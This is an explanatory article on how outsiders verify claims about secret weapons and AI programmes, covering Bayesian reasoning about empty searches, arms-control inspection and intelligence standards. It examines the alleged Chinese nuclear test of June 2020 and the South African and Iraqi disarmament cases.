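# Verifying claims about secret government weapons, surveillance and AI programmes from outside

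## What outsiders can check, and what secrecy keeps from them

Governments run some of their weapons, surveillance and computing programmes in secret. Rival states, journalists, former employees and sometimes the governments themselves make claims about these programmes. Verification means judging from evidence whether such a claim is true, while monitoring is the narrower task of collecting that evidence. Most people who want to know whether a claim is true are outsiders, meaning anyone without free access to the programme, such as a UN inspector, a foreign spy agency, a court or a university seismologist.

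Outsiders work from signatures, the observable traces that an activity leaves, such as a seismic wave, waste heat, a purchase or a death. Some programmes leave far more of these than others. A large underground nuclear explosion shakes instruments on other continents, while a few dozen people writing code in an existing office block may leave almost nothing. States have had the most practice with verifying claims about nuclear weapons. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) traces formal proposals for inspection back to the first resolution of the UN General Assembly, in January 1946. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements since then, against two major ones for every other kind of weapon.

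### Four different claims

People arguing about secret programmes tend to confuse four claims that each need separate evidence: that a programme exists, that it has advanced, that it has stopped, and that it never existed.

The existence of a secret programme is the easiest thing to prove, because one strong piece of evidence is enough, such as an undeclared plant or a dust sample containing uranium enriched far beyond what a power reactor needs. Strong evidence is evidence that an innocent explanation would very rarely produce, and many finds fall short of that. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) reports that in the early 1960s seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. There is similar ambiguity about the US allegation that China carried out a secret nuclear test in June 2020.

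To check a claim that a programme has advanced, outsiders need a measure of its performance, and preferably two from known dates. Budgets, recruits and purchases show effort, but not whether it produced results. Missiles are an unusually good source of such measurements because they transmit telemetry, or data about their performance, during test flights. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Congressional Research Service, 2011) reports that under the 1991 START treaty the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave their telemetry unencrypted and exchange the tapes, so that each could evaluate the other's missiles. Outsiders get no comparable data from a programme that never tests in the open.

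A claimed halt is even harder to verify. The outsider needs a baseline (what work was going on, and where), then evidence that the work ended, and some reason to believe that the people and materials did not move elsewhere. For nuclear material, inspectors depend on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the declared stock is, kept through seals, cameras and visits. The record goes out of date when those checks stop. In February 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, could not verify whether Iran had suspended enrichment, as reported in The Journal's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. The IAEA told its board that month that the longer it went without checking Iran's declared stocks, the greater the risk that it could give no assurance about them.

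A claim that a programme never existed gives inspectors no site to visit and no stock to seal. The only evidence is a search that found nothing, which is worth something only if the search would probably have found a programme had there been one. As Mayhew and colleagues explain, inspectors can check that a state's declaration is correct, meaning that what it lists is there, without knowing that it is complete, meaning that nothing has been left out. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 states that year. For another 61, which had accepted the same broader inspection rules, the agency could vouch only for the material they had declared.

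### What an empty search is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a number on this. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks, that the programme exists. Let *d* be the chance that the search would catch a real programme, which statisticians call its power. Assume for now that the search never raises a false alarm. Then:

P(exists, given that the search found nothing) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

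The numerator is the chance that the programme exists and the search missed it. The denominator adds the chance that there was nothing to find. With an even prior, *p* = 50%, a search with 90% power that finds nothing leaves a chance of 0.05/0.55, or 9%, that the programme exists. With 30% power, that chance is 0.35/0.85, or 41%, so finding nothing is only weak evidence that the programme doesn't exist.

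| Probability before the search | After an empty search with 30% power | With 60% power | With 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% | 9% |
| 80% | 74% | 62% | 29% |

Two people can interpret the same empty search honestly and still disagree, because they began with different estimates of how likely the programme was to exist. They can also disagree about the search's power, which is its chance of detecting a programme that does exist. Power depends on the programme's size, and every monitoring system has a detection threshold, the smallest activity it can reliably detect. A network with 90% power against a large explosion may have very little against a tiny one, so finding nothing means little until someone states the smallest activity the search would have detected.

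Repeating a weak search improves the chance of detection only slowly. It takes seven independent searches, each with a 30% chance of detecting a programme that exists, to match one search with a 90% chance. Repeated searches are also seldom independent. For example, satellite passes over the same building will all miss what is in its basement.

An analyst who believes that the target hides everything well is setting *d* near zero, so a search that finds nothing provides almost no information. According to Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, US analysts reasoned roughly this way about Iraq in 2002. The reasoning follows from the assumption, but an empty search can never raise the probability that a programme exists, so it is a mistake to grow more suspicious because inspectors found nothing.

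When a search does find something, the strength of that evidence depends partly on how often the sensor gives false alarms. Suppose a sensor detects 90% of real sites but also goes off 5% of the time when nothing is there. If a suspect site has an even chance of being real, an alarm raises the probability to 95%. If only one suspect site in a hundred is real, the same alarm raises it to just 15%.

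### Arms-control verification

States that sign arms treaties have built the most elaborate machinery for raising *d*. The process starts with the treaty text, since nobody can check compliance with a limit that the parties have not defined. The 2002 Moscow Treaty is the cautionary case. It capped deployed strategic warheads at 2,200 from the last day of 2012, but the two governments never agreed what counted as one. Each simply declared a number, the Congressional Research Service notes, and neither could confirm the other's. (The same trouble awaits anyone who promises a "pause" without saying what will stop.)

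Where the definitions are sound, the parties begin with declarations: lists of how many missiles, bombers or kilograms of uranium they have and where. Then they test the lists. National technical means, a state's own satellites, radars and electronic eavesdropping, do most of the work, and need no help from the watched state beyond a promise not to hide things from them. The strategic arms agreements of the 1970s relied on these alone. On-site inspection, a visit under agreed rules, came to US and Soviet missile facilities with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. Mayhew and colleagues list several kinds:

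- short-notice visits to one of many declared sites, so that the host cannot tidy them all;
- planned visits to watch the destruction of weapons;
- permanent posts at factory gates to count what comes out;
- challenge inspections at places where there should be nothing to see.

Under managed access, the host controls the inspectors' route and may cover equipment or put away papers, as long as the inspectors can still answer the question they came with. Restrictions are tighter for warheads. Engineers have designed information barriers, devices that measure an object's radiation, hide the raw data and report only whether the object passes, but no treaty has yet used them. If the acceptable range is too narrow, the result reveals something about the weapon's design, and if it is too wide, other radioactive material will pass as a warhead.

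In the 1970s, US officials called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond. The Reagan administration set a stricter standard, "effective" verification, which also covered smaller violations that might call for a political response. By the time officials were defending the INF Treaty before the Senate, the two standards sounded much alike. Paul Nitze, an adviser and negotiator under Reagan, promised "high confidence, not perfect confidence".

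A lower limit on weapons makes smaller violations significant, so inspectors must be able to find them. Mayhew and colleagues point out that hiding 10% of an agreed 4,000 warheads changes little, whereas one or two hidden warheads could matter a great deal under a total ban. Governments must also decide how much remaining risk to tolerate, a question that instruments cannot settle. Early in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that both figures were political judgements about acceptable doubt and did not come from seismology. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests.

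Verification has a decent record. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest system of each type: IAEA safeguards with the broader inspection rules, the later US-Russian missile treaties, and the global network of test-detection stations. However, a violation that nobody discovered would not appear in this record. An older version of IAEA safeguards, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. By April 2026, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals had also expired with no successor.

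### Intelligence assessment

Most secret programmes fall under no treaty, or under one with no inspectors. The public then often gets an intelligence assessment, which is a judgement by government analysts. In the United States, *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, sets the rules for writing these assessments. It comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies.

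Analysts working under the directive must keep two scales apart. One is likelihood, how probable the thing itself is, and it has seven bands with fixed wording:

| Wording | Probability |
|---|---|
| almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
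| almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

The likelihood scale has no band for zero or 100%. The other scale, confidence, reflects how much source material there is, how good it is, and how well the analysts understand the subject. Analysts can judge something very likely with low confidence, for instance because a single plausible informant reported it. They can also have high confidence that the odds are roughly even, having studied good evidence that points both ways. ODNI bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence so that readers don't confuse the two.

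This system is sensible, but newspapers routinely misreport "low confidence" as "unlikely". The directive also doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence. The National Intelligence University, the US government's college for intelligence staff, found that agencies have used the levels inconsistently as a result, so one agency's "moderate confidence" may not match another's.

ODNI also tells analysts to separate evidence from assumption, weigh rival explanations and name the signs that would change their minds. Those parts of an assessment would be the most useful to an outsider, but public summaries often leave them out. Without them, an outsider can't tell whether three agencies that agree are relying on three separate sources or the same one.

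### Classification

Classification legally restricts information to people who have both a clearance at the right level and a need for that particular information in their official work. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, defines three US levels by the harm that officials could reasonably expect from a leak: "damage" to national security for confidential material, "serious damage" for secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for top secret. For the most sensitive programmes, officials add separate access lists. An insider's sincere denial may therefore be worth little, because people can work down the corridor from a programme and never hear of it.

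Officials take particular care to protect sources and methods, the people and techniques that produce intelligence, so accusing governments hide evidence too. A government that has intercepted a rival's messages can prove its accusation by publishing them, but the rival then changes its codes. Coe and Vaynman connect this to what the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call a disclosure dilemma, in which a state that reveals its proof of cheating may lose its ability to detect later cheating. The public therefore often has to judge claims about a secret programme without knowing where the evidence came from.

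Cleared overseers, who include legislators, judges and board members, can see secret material but are allowed to publish little of it. They can test a claim properly, but the public mostly has only their word that they did. Legal doctrines that block lawsuits and requests for records keep much of the other information from the public. The same executive order forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders have no easy way to tell whether officials obey.

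### When inspection would reveal too much

A state often refuses inspections even when it has nothing forbidden to hide. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman explain why. Arming is expensive for both sides, so rivals ought to prefer a deal, yet they rarely make one. The usual explanation is fear of cheating. Enough inspectors could remove that fear, but inspectors who can see everything relevant to the deal will also see other things, such as which bases are weak, where stocks have run down and how the ruler's bodyguards work.

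Their model has a state B that might arm and a state A that watches. In each period an attempt to arm costs B an amount *k* and succeeds with probability λ. Success is obvious to everyone. If the attempt fails, A still detects it with probability τ. B will refrain from cheating in secret if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

*S* is what the two sides save by having a deal. A can offer this saving to B as a reward and withdraw it if A discovers that B has cheated. *G* is how much better off B would be if it were newly armed than if it were punished, and δ discounts the next period relative to this one. The left-hand side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. For any given temptation, the deal works only if τ reaches a minimum, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. As in the Bayes calculation above, they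 assume that A can miss real cheating but never raises a false alarm.

Letting in inspectors raises τ, but what they learn may also increase what A could gain by attacking B or out-arming it. Beyond some level of openness, A would do better to use that knowledge than to keep the deal. That level is the ceiling, or security requirement, and a deal is possible only if the floor lies below it. If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, there would be no ceiling, and a deal would always be possible however strong the temptation.

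The trade-off does not arise where satellites and spies are enough to check compliance. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The trade-off is also slight where inspectors would be near few other secrets, and negotiators can sometimes reduce it. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for the INF Treaty, then realised that it did not want Soviet officers in its factories. The final treaty had a permanent inspection post at one plant on each side, and the Americans devised a sensor to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one without revealing how the permitted one worked. A trusted third party could in principle also protect secrets by reporting only "complying" or "not complying", provided that neither side's spies infiltrate it.

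This constraint is severe when the weapon is small, quick to make or difficult to tell from civilian goods, and when it is housed in the same building as other secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) argues more generally that the harder it is to distinguish a technology's military use from its civilian use, the better the intelligence or the more intrusive the inspection has to be. Between the world wars, Britain refused inspection of its land and air forces partly because it had so little to show. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which was relying on British protection.

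It is unclear how far this trade-off explains the rarity of arms control. Coe and Vaynman's best evidence is the INF Treaty, where talks over the same missiles failed while the trade-off looked severe and succeeded once it looked mild. But Mikhail Gorbachev also took power between the two rounds, and he may have accepted the risks of inspection more readily because he wanted a deal. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, gives politics a larger role, arguing that opponents of a treaty can always describe another conceivable evasion and demand that inspectors be able to catch it. Coe and Vaynman reply that such opponents win only because the inspections that would satisfy them are too revealing to accept. Both explanations can apply to the same negotiation, and historians will not always be able to tell from the archives how much each mattered.

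Daley applies the argument to AI and places it between the easy and the hard cases. A large cluster of AI chips is easier to detect because it is a visible industrial plant that draws a great deal of power, but its use is harder to establish because the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research and military work. Better analysis software could make verification harder, because the more monitors can infer from a state's records, the fewer records the state will hand over. Daley proposes designing monitoring to separate the answer about compliance from all other information, but concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

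A refusal to admit inspectors can be weak evidence of guilt, because an innocent state may also have secrets to protect. Suppose a guilty state would turn inspectors away 95% of the time and an innocent one would do so 80% of the time. An outsider who thought guilt 50% likely before a refusal would then raise that estimate to only 54%.

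## The alleged Chinese nuclear test of June 2020

The United States says that China set off an underground nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 near Lop Nur, its nuclear test site in Xinjiang. Seismologists have found a signal from the minute of the alleged explosion, but it is too weak for them to tell what caused it. Claims about underground nuclear explosions should normally be easy to check, because these explosions leave a stronger trace than almost anything else a government does in secret.

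### The accusation

For years, US officials had hinted at Chinese testing. In May 2019 Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that China was using "explosive containment chambers" at the site. That August the State Department expressed "concerns" in its report on treaty compliance and judged that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018". But it did not allege a violation, as *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) notes.

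The 2020 edition of the report also described extensive digging at Lop Nur and said that China often blocked data from monitoring stations on its own territory. Christopher Ford, a former senior State Department official who helped prepare it, recalls that a classified annex contained more. *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (Ford, 2026) states that officials drafted the report before 22 June 2020. The report therefore cannot be evidence about that day, although it bears on how likely a test was beforehand.

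The direct accusation came on 6 February 2026, the day after the last US-Russian treaty on nuclear arsenals expired. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told a UN disarmament forum in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosions, "including preparing for tests" with planned yields of hundreds of tons (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He gave one date, 22 June 2020, and said the Chinese military had hidden its testing by "decoupling", or setting off the bomb in a large cavity to muffle the explosion.

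DiNanno's wording is muddled, since preparing for a test is not the same as conducting one. Zhou (2026), in the state-run China Daily article *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations*, took the speech to mean that the 2020 test had a yield in the hundreds of tons, which DiNanno had not said. When a reporter asked on 17 February whether China had carried out any test of that size, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, replied that he had no more information. The United States is thus accusing China of one dated test of unknown size, some undated tests, and plans for larger ones.

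Most of the public evidence is in the transcript of Yeaw's remarks at a Washington think tank, Hudson Institute's *Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty* (2026). At 09:18 GMT, seismic station PS23 at Makanchi in Kazakhstan recorded a magnitude 2.75 event. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but "a singular explosion". He said it matched neither an earthquake nor a mining blast, in which miners fire a series of charges in quick succession. When a journalist asked whether the conclusion also rested on secret intelligence, he answered, "What I can tell you today is what I've already told you."

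Neither official used the standard wording for intelligence assessments. DiNanno said that the US government "is aware" of the tests, a phrase that indicates neither a probability nor a level of confidence. The 2019 report, by contrast, had used the word "probably".

China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. The point about motive has some merit. In October 2025 President Trump had announced that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno went straight from that announcement to the accusation. Yeaw argued that restraint had left the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". Ford finds the accusation "highly credible", but he is hardly a neutral judge. He has publicly recommended small US tests since 2024, and both DiNanno and Yeaw once worked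 under him.

The US government's motives may help explain why the details came out in 2026. A former senior US official told CNN that the information about the alleged 2020 test had been declassified, so somebody in government decided to make it public. Those motives are much weaker evidence of whether a bomb went off. China's denial is also weak evidence, because China would deny a test whether or not it had carried one out.

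### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction. This mostly produces compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the ground along their direction of travel. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, and that motion produces strong shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side. Compressional waves travel faster, so an analyst can measure the two kinds separately. Strong compressional waves and weak shear waves suggest an explosion.

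NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, found this pattern in the signal from 22 June, which favours the US account. But earthquakes radiate unevenly, so a station in the wrong direction can record weak shear waves from an ordinary earthquake. Analysts normally allow for this by comparing stations on several sides of the source, but here they had only one good recording. NORSAR warned that natural earthquakes can look similar in such conditions, Liang reports, and concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute a nuclear test. Ben Dando, its head of seismology, told the US broadcaster NPR, "I would not say that there's really strong conclusive evidence" (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

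The location is also uncertain because there is so little data. Yeaw put the explosion "right near" the test site. The international test-ban organisation, which runs the Kazakh station, found two tiny events twelve seconds apart and published rough coordinates for each. The two points are about 60 kilometres apart, and Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, puts both well over 100 kilometres from the site. The coordinates could easily be wrong by that much, so they don't refute Yeaw, but the location adds little to his case. Stations inside China might have settled the matter, but neither Yeaw nor the organisation cited a reading from one.

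Even a perfect seismic record could show only that something exploded, not that it was nuclear, because a few tonnes of ordinary explosive would shake the ground in much the same way. Yeaw nevertheless told his audience that the nuclear chain reaction was "pretty obvious from the seismic graphs". The direct evidence would be radioactive gas or dust, and Osugi notes that nobody has announced finding any. That is only weak evidence against a test, since a well-sealed explosion may leak nothing that a distant station could detect.

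### How a cavity muffles a blast

When engineers pack a bomb tightly into rock, the explosion crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong seismic wave. If they hang the same bomb in the middle of a large cavity, most of the energy goes into raising the pressure of the gas inside. The shock is much weaker when it reaches the walls, so a distant station records what looks like a far smaller explosion. The decoupling factor is the bomb's real yield divided by its apparent yield.

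Both superpowers tried muffling a nuclear explosion in an underground cavity during the Cold War. The United States exploded a device called Sterling in a salt dome in Mississippi. The Soviet Union used a cavity at Azgir, in Kazakhstan, and hid that explosion from foreign seismometers, according to Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*. A 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences said the largest recorded reduction in seismic signal was a factor of 70, in salt, and gave a range of 20 to 40 for other rock. Tunnels are easier to dig than round chambers but muffle less, and Kitov gives a factor of about 5 to 10 for them.

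It is unclear which of these applies to Lop Nur. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, describe the area as a salt lake and therefore well suited to decoupling. Liang notes that China's known tests there were in granite and other rock. Unless someone shows that China has dug a chamber in salt, 20 to 40 is the safer assumption.

The calculation starts from the apparent yield. Yeaw put it at 10 tonnes of TNT for a nuclear explosion packed tightly in hard rock, Ford reports, or 5 tonnes for conventional explosive. NORSAR's range, as Osugi gives it, is 3 to 15 tonnes. (Dando spoke more loosely to NPR of "tens of tons".) Estimates spread this widely partly because magnitude is a logarithmic scale, on which a small error becomes a large error in yield. Multiplying by the decoupling factor gives the real yield in tonnes:

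| Apparent yield | Tunnel (factor 5–10) | Chamber in rock (20–40) | Chamber in salt (70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tonnes | 15–30 | 60–120 | 210 |
| 10 tonnes | 50–100 | 200–400 | 700 |
| 15 tonnes | 75–150 | 300–600 | 1,050 |

The same signal could therefore come from an unmuffled blast of 3 tonnes or a muffled one of about a thousand tonnes. Yeaw himself said the true yield was "impossible to tell". The yield affects what China might have gained. According to the National Academies report, as Liang summarises it, nuclear tests below 100 tonnes are useful mainly for checking safety and developing simple low-yield devices. Between 100 and 1,000 tonnes, a country can start to improve more advanced designs.

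The test-ban organisation says that its network can identify nuclear explosions from about 500 tonnes upwards. That threshold applies to the apparent yield, and 10 tonnes is one-fiftieth of it. If a cavity reduces the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, a bomb would have to reach 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes before it looked like 500. However, the size of the cavity also limits how large a test a state can hide. Kitov estimates that hiding 1,000 tonnes takes a cavity about 20 metres in radius. If the volume grows in proportion to the yield, 200 to 400 tonnes would need a radius of 12 to 15 metres. That means excavating roughly 7,000 to 13,000 cubic metres of rock, which is a big job but feasible for a state. Hiding 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes would need a radius of around 45 to 55 metres.

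*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, relies heavily on this arithmetic. It multiplies 10 tonnes by 20 to 40, then argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tonnes strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. This argument is close to circular, since the only reason to multiply by 20 or more is a prior belief that China was hiding a bomb in a chamber. Without that belief, the yield stays at about 10 tonnes, and conventional explosives are a possible source.

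SWP also treats the second event as a sign that the chamber collapsed after the blast. That could be right, but it does not fit easily with Yeaw's "singular explosion", and it requires the published coordinates to be badly wrong, since they put the two events 60 kilometres apart.

### What the outside checks could have detected

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) checks compliance with a 1996 treaty that bans all nuclear explosions. Its monitoring system has 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. They monitor the ground, oceans and air for waves, and sample the air for radioactive material.

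On 6 February, in response to DiNanno's speech, the CTBTO (2026) said that the system had not detected "any event consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion". On 17 February, the CTBTO (2026) reported the two small events at 09:18. It said that they were "far below" 500 tonnes and that nobody could assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

Osugi finds it unclear why the organisation reported nothing and then, eleven days later, reported two events. The two statements are compatible, because a network can record a tremor without its analysts being able to identify its cause, and the first statement ruled out only a recognisable nuclear explosion. The organisation was also responding to reports of tests in the hundreds of tonnes, before Yeaw had given the time of the alleged test to the minute. Still, the wording of the first statement made it easy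 to conclude that nothing had happened. Yeaw complained that the organisation had previously said it could detect any test anywhere and was only now admitting to limits.

The 500-tonne figure applies to the network as a whole, but seismologists can detect smaller explosions at sites they know well. Ford notes that a 2002 National Academies study put the threshold at the Russian test site on Novaya Zemlya at 10 tonnes or less. Liang cites a 2020 report in which two experts at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, argued that recordings of past tests could help the CTBTO's system detect new ones as small as a few tonnes at the same site.

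Other researchers searched public earthquake records and found nothing at the test site. Six days before Yeaw gave the time of the alleged test, NPR (2026) reported that the arms-control analyst Jeffrey Lewis had seen no sign of an explosion. Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found only a magnitude 4.1 earthquake about 200 kilometres away, 80 minutes after the alleged test. The CTBTO's reviewed catalogue lists an event in the same minute, almost certainly the same earthquake. But Kitov estimates that this catalogue is complete for the region only down to about magnitude 4, so it would usually miss an event of magnitude 2.75. These searches could have ruled out a large, unmuffled test, but they had very little chance of finding the small one that the United States describes.

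Ivan Kitov, a seismologist, searched the CTBTO's raw data for 21 to 23 June 2020 using a method that can detect signals ordinary processing misses. He took recordings of 76 known events as templates and had a computer look for matching wave shapes. The search covered an area about the size of France and produced 30 candidate events, 12 of them on 22 June. Analysts have not reviewed them, and Kitov does not identify any as the alleged test.

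This search could also have missed a test. At regional distances, a template works only for events within a few kilometres of the original event, and 76 templates leave most of the area uncovered. The templates also seem to come from a catalogue that starts in 2003, seven years after China's last declared test, so none would be a recording of a nuclear explosion at Lop Nur.

Twenty of Kitov's 30 candidates occurred between 06:00 and 15:00, which he takes as a hint that most came from mines and other industry. The alleged test, at 09:18, is in the same window. Small events are common enough that it matters how US officials settled on that minute. If officials already had secret intelligence pointing to 09:18, the chance of an unrelated candidate falling in that minute would be only about 1%, and the match would be strong evidence. If they knew only the date and then searched the seismic data,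 they had perhaps a dozen events to choose from. The United States has not said which happened.

Ford thinks officials must have had other intelligence, because seismometers cannot reveal that China was preparing larger tests. That is a reasonable inference about the preparations, but it doesn't show that the intelligence also covered 22 June.

Satellite images might have revealed the digging. Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020, the second taken three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. They caution that China could have used another part of the very large site or left no visible mark. The comparison also would not reveal a chamber dug before March. Analysts have found plenty of construction at Lop Nur since 2020, including at least one new tunnel, but SWP notes that similar work is under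 way at the American and Russian sites.

### What counts as a nuclear test

The treaty sets no minimum yield. The United States reads it as a "zero-yield" ban, meaning that any self-sustaining chain reaction is a violation, however small. In a supercritical chain reaction, each splitting atom causes on average more than one other to split, so the reaction grows. In a subcritical experiment, the reaction dies out. The United States has conducted 34 subcritical experiments since 1992, by SWP's count. Hydronuclear tests go supercritical only briefly and release very little nuclear energy. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2026) treats them as violations of the ban.

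Sources differ on how far governments agree on what counts as a nuclear test. Rodgers and Bermudez say the treaty has no agreed definition and that negotiators left it out on purpose. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests* says negotiators did agree on the supercritical standard, citing State Department fact sheets. Ashley complained in 2019 that China had joined Russia in weakening a joint statement by the five recognised nuclear powers that would have confirmed a common understanding of zero yield.

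The argument matters less for the June 2020 event than it seems to, because Yeaw never said that all 10 tonnes were nuclear yield. That much nuclear yield would mean a supercritical chain reaction and a clear violation. But he used "yield-producing" for anything supercritical, including a hydronuclear test, in which conventional explosives could supply most of the energy. If he meant a hydronuclear test, the seismic signal cannot distinguish the violation from a permitted experiment.

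The definition matters far more for the wider accusation. In March 2026 the Washington Post reported that US intelligence agencies believe China has conducted a series of very-low-yield tests in recent years, according to UNITED24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban*. The Soviet Union ran small experiments in steel vessels that could contain a blast equivalent to 50 kilograms of TNT, one two-hundredth of Yeaw's 10 tonnes. The containment chambers that Ashley mentioned may serve a similar purpose. Seismic stations in other countries could not reliably detect such experiments, so outsiders have no practical way to verify a strict zero-yield ban from a distance.

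Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that if the United States insists on testing, the nuclear powers could permit very small tests, perhaps below 500 tonnes, and monitor them openly. But a 500-tonne limit could be checked from far away only if nobody muffled a larger explosion by setting it off in a chamber.

### Why nobody can inspect the site

Under the treaty, a country that suspects a nuclear test can ask for an explanation. If it isn't satisfied, it can request an on-site inspection, in which an international team would look for evidence around the estimated source. States may also announce chemical explosions above 300 tonnes in advance to avoid false alarms.

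None of this is available until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 named states. Nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed the treaty. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The United States, as the accuser, and China, as the accused, could each bring an inspection closer by ratifying, but neither could bring the treaty into force alone.

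In the meantime, the organisation is practising with exercises such as a mock inspection in Namibia in November 2026, which involved about 250 experts from more than 60 countries. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, described it in Коммерсантъ's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026). A real inspection of Lop Nur would now miss some of the best evidence, because the short-lived radioactive gases released by a recent explosion would have decayed long ago, but inspectors might still find a chamber if they knew where to dig.

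Governments could also arrange visits without the treaty. SWP reports that the Biden administration invited observers from the other recognised nuclear powers to the US test site in Nevada, but China and Russia declined. Yeaw said Washington had sent cables to Beijing and Moscow about its suspicions. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that by September 2026 the United States and China were talking quietly about China's growing arsenal, amid US doubts about China's compliance with the test ban.

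The United States is also trying to get better at recognising decoupled explosions. To that end, its National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives in a tunnel at the Nevada site on 30 September 2026, according to *US says it conducted experiment* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Scientists added radiotracers, radioactive substances that instruments can follow, and will use the data to check their models and refine their detection software. The agency ran related experiments between 2021 and 2023. Rodgers and Bermudez speculate that these helped US analysts reinterpret the 2020 data, which might explain why DiNanno sounded much surer than earlier reports. They also raise the possibility that China was running its own detection experiment.

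Yeaw urged seismologists around the world to examine the data and raise the matter with their Chinese counterparts. At least one specialist cannot do so. Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who has studied underground nuclear tests, has been detained in China since November 2024 on spying charges, according to his supporters and Senator Edward Markey, who calls the detention wrongful. CNN covered the case in *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months* (Valerio and McCarthy, 2026). *Američkom seizmologu prijeti smrtna kazna u Kini* (Novak, 2026) reports that Chen could face life imprisonment or the death penalty if convicted. The detention began fifteen months before DiNanno's speech, and there is no good reason to assume it is connected to the June 2020 event.

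## South Africa and Iraq: proving that weapons no longer exist

In the 1990s, South Africa and Iraq both said they had destroyed their weapons, and outsiders had to confirm that the weapons were gone. Each country had destroyed weapons in secret, without inspectors present, and each was largely telling the truth about it. The IAEA found South Africa's account credible within six months, but Iraq's was still in dispute when the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

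### Six bombs, dismantled in secret

South Africa began secret research on nuclear explosives in 1971, at first for use in mining, and turned it into a small weapons programme in 1974. The state-owned Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) enriched the uranium and completed the first bomb in November 1979. Armscor, the state arms company, had built five more by the end of 1989 and made the uranium core for a seventh. All were gun-type weapons, a simple design that fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. The fullest official account of the programme is the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993).

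In November 1989 the government decided to end its nuclear weapons programme. On 26 February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered staff to dismantle the bombs and melt down the uranium. Armscor returned the last of the uranium to the AEC on 6 September 1991, ten days before South Africa's new inspection agreement with the IAEA came into force.

South Africa's first declaration under that agreement therefore listed a large stock of highly enriched uranium and no weapons. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer who was an IAEA inspector in both South Africa and Iraq, points out in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that the country had no duty to explain what the uranium had been for, although foreign observers guessed correctly. In September 1992 the inspectors, who had not yet been told about the bombs, reported no evidence of anything missing from the declared lists of material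 and facilities. Even a complete inventory does not show what a state used its material and facilities for in the past.

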